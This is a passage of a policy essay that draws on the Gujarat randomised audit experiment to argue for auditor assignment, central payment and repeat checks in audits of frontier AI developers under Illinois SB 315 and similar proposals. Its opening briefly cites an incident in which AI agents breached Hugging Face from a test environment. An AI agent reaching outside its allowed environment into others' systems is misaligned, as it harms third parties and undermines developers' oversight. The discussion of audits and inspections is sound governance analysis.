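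The Hugging Face breach would have fallen into the first category. OpenAI would have had to report it, preserve the agents' logs and inform Hugging Face. In return, OpenAI could have expected a smaller fine, but Hugging Face could still have sued. If an agent reached the edge of its test environment and stopped because a server was offline, the incident would fall into the last category, and the developer could report it without risking a fine. But the developer would also have little to fear from staying silent, unless somebody else could find the logs.

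## Checking the reports: the Gujarat audit experiment and audits of AI developers

A government that can't read a developer's logs can require an independent auditor to do so. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large AI developers from 2028. Audits help only if auditors have good reasons to report the truth, and the best evidence on this comes from an experiment with textile factories in Gujarat, in western India.

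Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of the plants, then compared the auditors' reports and the plants' pollution with those at the rest.

### Auditors who worked for the plants

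Gujarat's High Court introduced India's first third-party environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm every year. The firm's staff visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the state pollution control board.

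The audit system had strong safeguards on paper. Members of an audit team needed scientific degrees, and the team needed recertification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Proposals for AI auditing often include similar rules.

But the plant still chose and paid the auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800), while plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. An auditor who invented the readings could give plants the clean report and low price they wanted.

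The Board thought the reports were unreliable and mostly gave them a cursory review. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), manufacturers opposing the scheme in court complained that the Board had never done anything with the reports. In 2010 the High Court kept the audits and ordered the Board to act on them.

### What the experiment changed

The sample was all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

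- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew lots to decide which auditor each plant had to use.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough for proper measurements and a modest profit.
- **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

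Late in the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at some plants still under the old system. This let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups. The table shows how many readings for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Repeat readings just under the limit |
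|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 59% of the repeat readings were above the limit, compared with only 7% of the auditors' readings. The repeat readings also didn't cluster just under the limit as the auditors' did. They would have if plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if officials had set the limit at a level most plants already met. A figure just under the limit was probably attractive to invent because it kept the plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously good.

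Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore came from changing the firms' incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

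### Why the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction.

Nearly all of this came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This was probably because the Board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when an inspector found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to these penalties.

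The size of the average effect on pollution is less certain than the change in reporting, partly because it depends on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

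The penalties matter for AI because accurate audits alone might not have changed what the plants did. In the year before the experiment, the Board cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits. California's fines are so small that a developer might just pay them, even if an auditor accurately reported that it had broken a promise.

### The parts of the package

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. Two results offer some evidence. Reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately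 after one of their plants received a surprise check.

The changes also seem to depend on each other. If a government only raised auditors' pay, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. If it only repeated some of their readings, a plant could still look for a lenient auditor. If it only assigned auditors at random, their fees might still be too low to cover the measurements. A legislature that adopts just one of these changes can't assume it will get the same results as the experiment.

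Two years may also be too short to reveal how people would exploit the new system. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat nevertheless extended the reform. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the Board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academics in 2012 and put the changes into effect in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice.

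### Random auditors and targeted inspections

Random assignment was less successful when applied to inspections. The same team doubled the rate of inspection at some plants in Gujarat and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials had chosen. Officials concentrated their inspections on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. In simulations using a model the researchers fitted to the experiment, inspections that officials targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate is consistent with the finding that the random visits achieved little.

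The two studies are compatible because randomly assigning auditors removes a company's discretion over who audits it, while random inspections remove officials' discretion to use what they know when choosing where to inspect. An AI regulator should therefore prevent developers from choosing their auditors, but let its own inspectors decide which models and teams to examine.

Suppose a developer has 100 internal projects that use agents, and five have serious monitoring failures. Ten random inspections would find 0.5 of the five on average. If inspectors chose projects using past incidents and tips from staff, and this made each inspection three times as likely to find one of the five, ten inspections would find 1.5 on average.

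But inspectors can be wrong about where the danger is. The 2018 study found that Gujarat's officials had poor information about pollution despite their success at targeting. It makes sense to keep a few inspections random, so that no team can be sure of avoiding one and to test the inspectors' judgement. If inspectors keep finding failures on random visits to projects they had considered safe, they need better information.

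### Illinois and the choice of auditor

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it borrows heavily from California's and New York's laws but also requires large frontier developers to "retain an independent third party" to audit their compliance every year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the audit requirement to a year later, so developers will report under the Act for a year before they must be audited.

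Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. This improves on California's law, which requires no audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Illinois law also sets rules for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing audit results.

The developer still hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. A legal requirement for independence helps, but Gujarat's own safeguards (certification, limits on repeat appointments and the threat of decertification) achieved little when hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

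An auditor's reputation may be worth more in frontier AI than in Gujarat's textile industry, since only a few firms will do the work and journalists will read their reports. But each client would also be worth more. If an audit firm works for three of six developers and earns the same from each, one critical report could cost it a third of its revenue. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that reputation may work better in a concentrated market, but add that recent American experience suggests it isn't enough without oversight.

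Other American proposals also let companies largely choose their own auditors. California's AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. A registry makes it easier to exclude a bad auditor, but a developer could still choose the most lenient one on the list. SB 813, a Californian bill from the same year, would let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. In its original form, it offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits, which gives companies a reason to seek certification. But if several bodies compete for their business, those bodies may have a reason to be lenient.

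In a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, leading developers promised to hire outside auditors, and they may have them in place long before Illinois requires it. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and a company that ignored a critical audit wouldn't be breaking the law.

| | Who selects the auditor or certifier | What could follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | Fines or closure, but the Board rarely relied on the reports |
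| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | Fines, closure or disconnection |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Pressure from published results, and penalties if the developer broke the law |
| California AB 1405, as proposed in 2025 | The company, from enrolled auditors | Depends on the law that requires the audit |
| California SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | The developer, from approved bodies | No certificate, so no protection in lawsuits |
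| White House accord | The developer | No legal penalty |

A state could adopt the Gujarat approach without employing its own auditors. It would approve several firms, assign one to each developer at random, and pay them from a fund that all the developers pay into. If each audit cost $5 million, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer would pay 1% of its revenue, and the largest companies would pay a much smaller share. New York already makes large developers pay a share of the costs when they register, so there is a precedent for this kind of charge.

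Auditors' assignments should probably last longer than a year. An auditor needs months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, and replacing the auditor every year would waste that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings for this reason. A three-year term that the developer can't shorten or extend would give the auditor time to learn without having to please the developer.

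### What an AI auditor would need to see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that go well beyond checking that a company has filed the right documents. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they might benefit from more demand for audits, but they also know from experience what companies tend to withhold.

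The proposal covers the whole organisation, including models that only the developer's staff can use. This matters because an auditor could examine a finished model thoroughly and learn nothing about whether anyone reads its agents' logs. Auditors might need access to the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. How much access they need would depend on the audit's scope and how confident they have to be in its conclusions.

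Brundage and colleagues express that confidence in four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it offers | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; auditors rely heavily on information from the company | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader look at the organisation | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
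| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at AAL-2 | Research and pilots; not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Research and pilots; not yet feasible |

The levels are useful because they would stop a company from presenting a limited review as proof that nothing is wrong. Suppose an auditor confirms that a developer's summary of its biological tests matches the test results the developer handed over. That is useful to know, but the developer could still have run another test and withheld the result. To find a missing test, the auditor would need evidence the developer hadn't selected, such as computing records that show every test run.

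Even at AAL-2, an auditor can't rule out serious deception. A regulator should therefore treat a good audit as one piece of evidence and keep its own power to inspect.

An annual audit can also go out of date quickly. Suppose an auditor concludes in January that a developer's agents can't reach the internet, and in March the developer gives them access. The report was accurate in January, but anyone who relied on it in April would be wrong. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when an assumption no longer held. They also want extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of things that change from day to day. Illinois could keep its annual audit and also require developers to tell the auditor about such changes.

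To keep auditors independent, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. Evaluators have also suggested rules for themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proposal from the AI Evaluator Forum for minimum conditions on access to models, payment and when an evaluator should step aside.

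Disclosing that a developer pays its auditor reveals the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Brundage and colleagues say that other ways of paying auditors "should also be urgently explored". Given the results from Gujarat, I would go further and say that a government should at least test central payment before it relies on audits by firms that the developers have chosen.

### Government testers and embedded evaluators

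Governments could also copy the experiment's repeat checks. In Gujarat, people from engineering colleges that never audited the plants in the sample did these checks, so they had no clients there to protect. Government institutes that already test developers' models could do the repeat checks on AI audits.

An institute could check an audit by repeating a random sample of its tests. Suppose an auditor reports 50 test results and the institute repeats 20% of them. If the auditor has falsified five, the institute has about a 67% chance of repeating at least one of those (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). With six developers, this would mean 60 repeated tests a year. That is a lot for CAISSI, the small federal centre, but far less than testing every model from scratch.

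Repeating an AI test could be more reliable than repeating a pollution reading. A plant's emissions can change from day to day, but a developer can save the exact model that the auditor tested. The institute would still need the same tools, instructions and scoring rules the auditor used, and should run each test several times because models don't always give the same answer. It would also need a way to confirm that the developer had supplied the same model.

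Testing institutes are less useful for checking how a company operates. They can measure how well a model hacks into computers, but not whether an engineer ignored an alarm. Someone inside the company is more likely to notice that. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work within the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same.

Evaluators placed inside a developer resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, except that those inspectors work for the regulator and the plant can't dismiss them. If a developer can end an evaluator's placement after an awkward finding, the evaluator has the same conflict of interest as an auditor in the old Gujarat system. The terms of the placement should therefore say who appoints and pays the evaluators, which systems they can enter without asking, and whether they can go directly to a regulator.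 A fixed term would also help, because people who work alongside a safety team every day may come to see its failures as understandable. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests.

### Too few auditors, too many secrets and no agreed standard

One objection to mandatory audits is that hardly anyone is qualified to do them. Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers, which can pay more than audit firms can. If every large developer suddenly needed an audit, audit firms might send inexperienced staff with a checklist.

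The shortage of auditors is a good reason to limit audits to a few companies at first, but a weak reason to put them off. There are so few frontier developers that even a thorough system might need only a few hundred people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms without all the necessary skills could form consortia or subcontract. For example, an audit of a developer's security needs experienced security engineers, many of whom already work outside AI. More auditors wouldn't guarantee quality. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and the old system still produced false reports.

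Companies also worry about secrecy, because a spy could bribe, or a competitor could hire, any auditor who has seen a model's weights or training methods. This risk is serious because a stolen model can't be recovered. But auditors can often verify a claim without taking any material off the company's premises. A few of them could read the most sensitive files there, under a strict confidentiality agreement, and tell the rest of the team only their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

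The hardest objection to answer is that nobody agrees on what a safe developer should do. An auditor in Gujarat could compare a reading with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but an AI auditor has no similar figure for how much biological testing is enough and won't find one in a vague company framework.

This is a good argument against asking auditors to certify that a developer is safe, but a much weaker one against asking them to check facts. An auditor doesn't need an agreed standard to find out whether three outside biologists tested a model, how many hours they worked, when an engineer first noticed an incident, or whether the developer left a failed test out of its summary. Many of these facts are already in the developer's report, and the auditor can check what it states against the records.

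Auditors could begin with these factual checks while regulators work out minimum standards. The results would also help regulators set those standards by giving them verified figures on what careful developers already do instead of figures companies supplied at a workshop.
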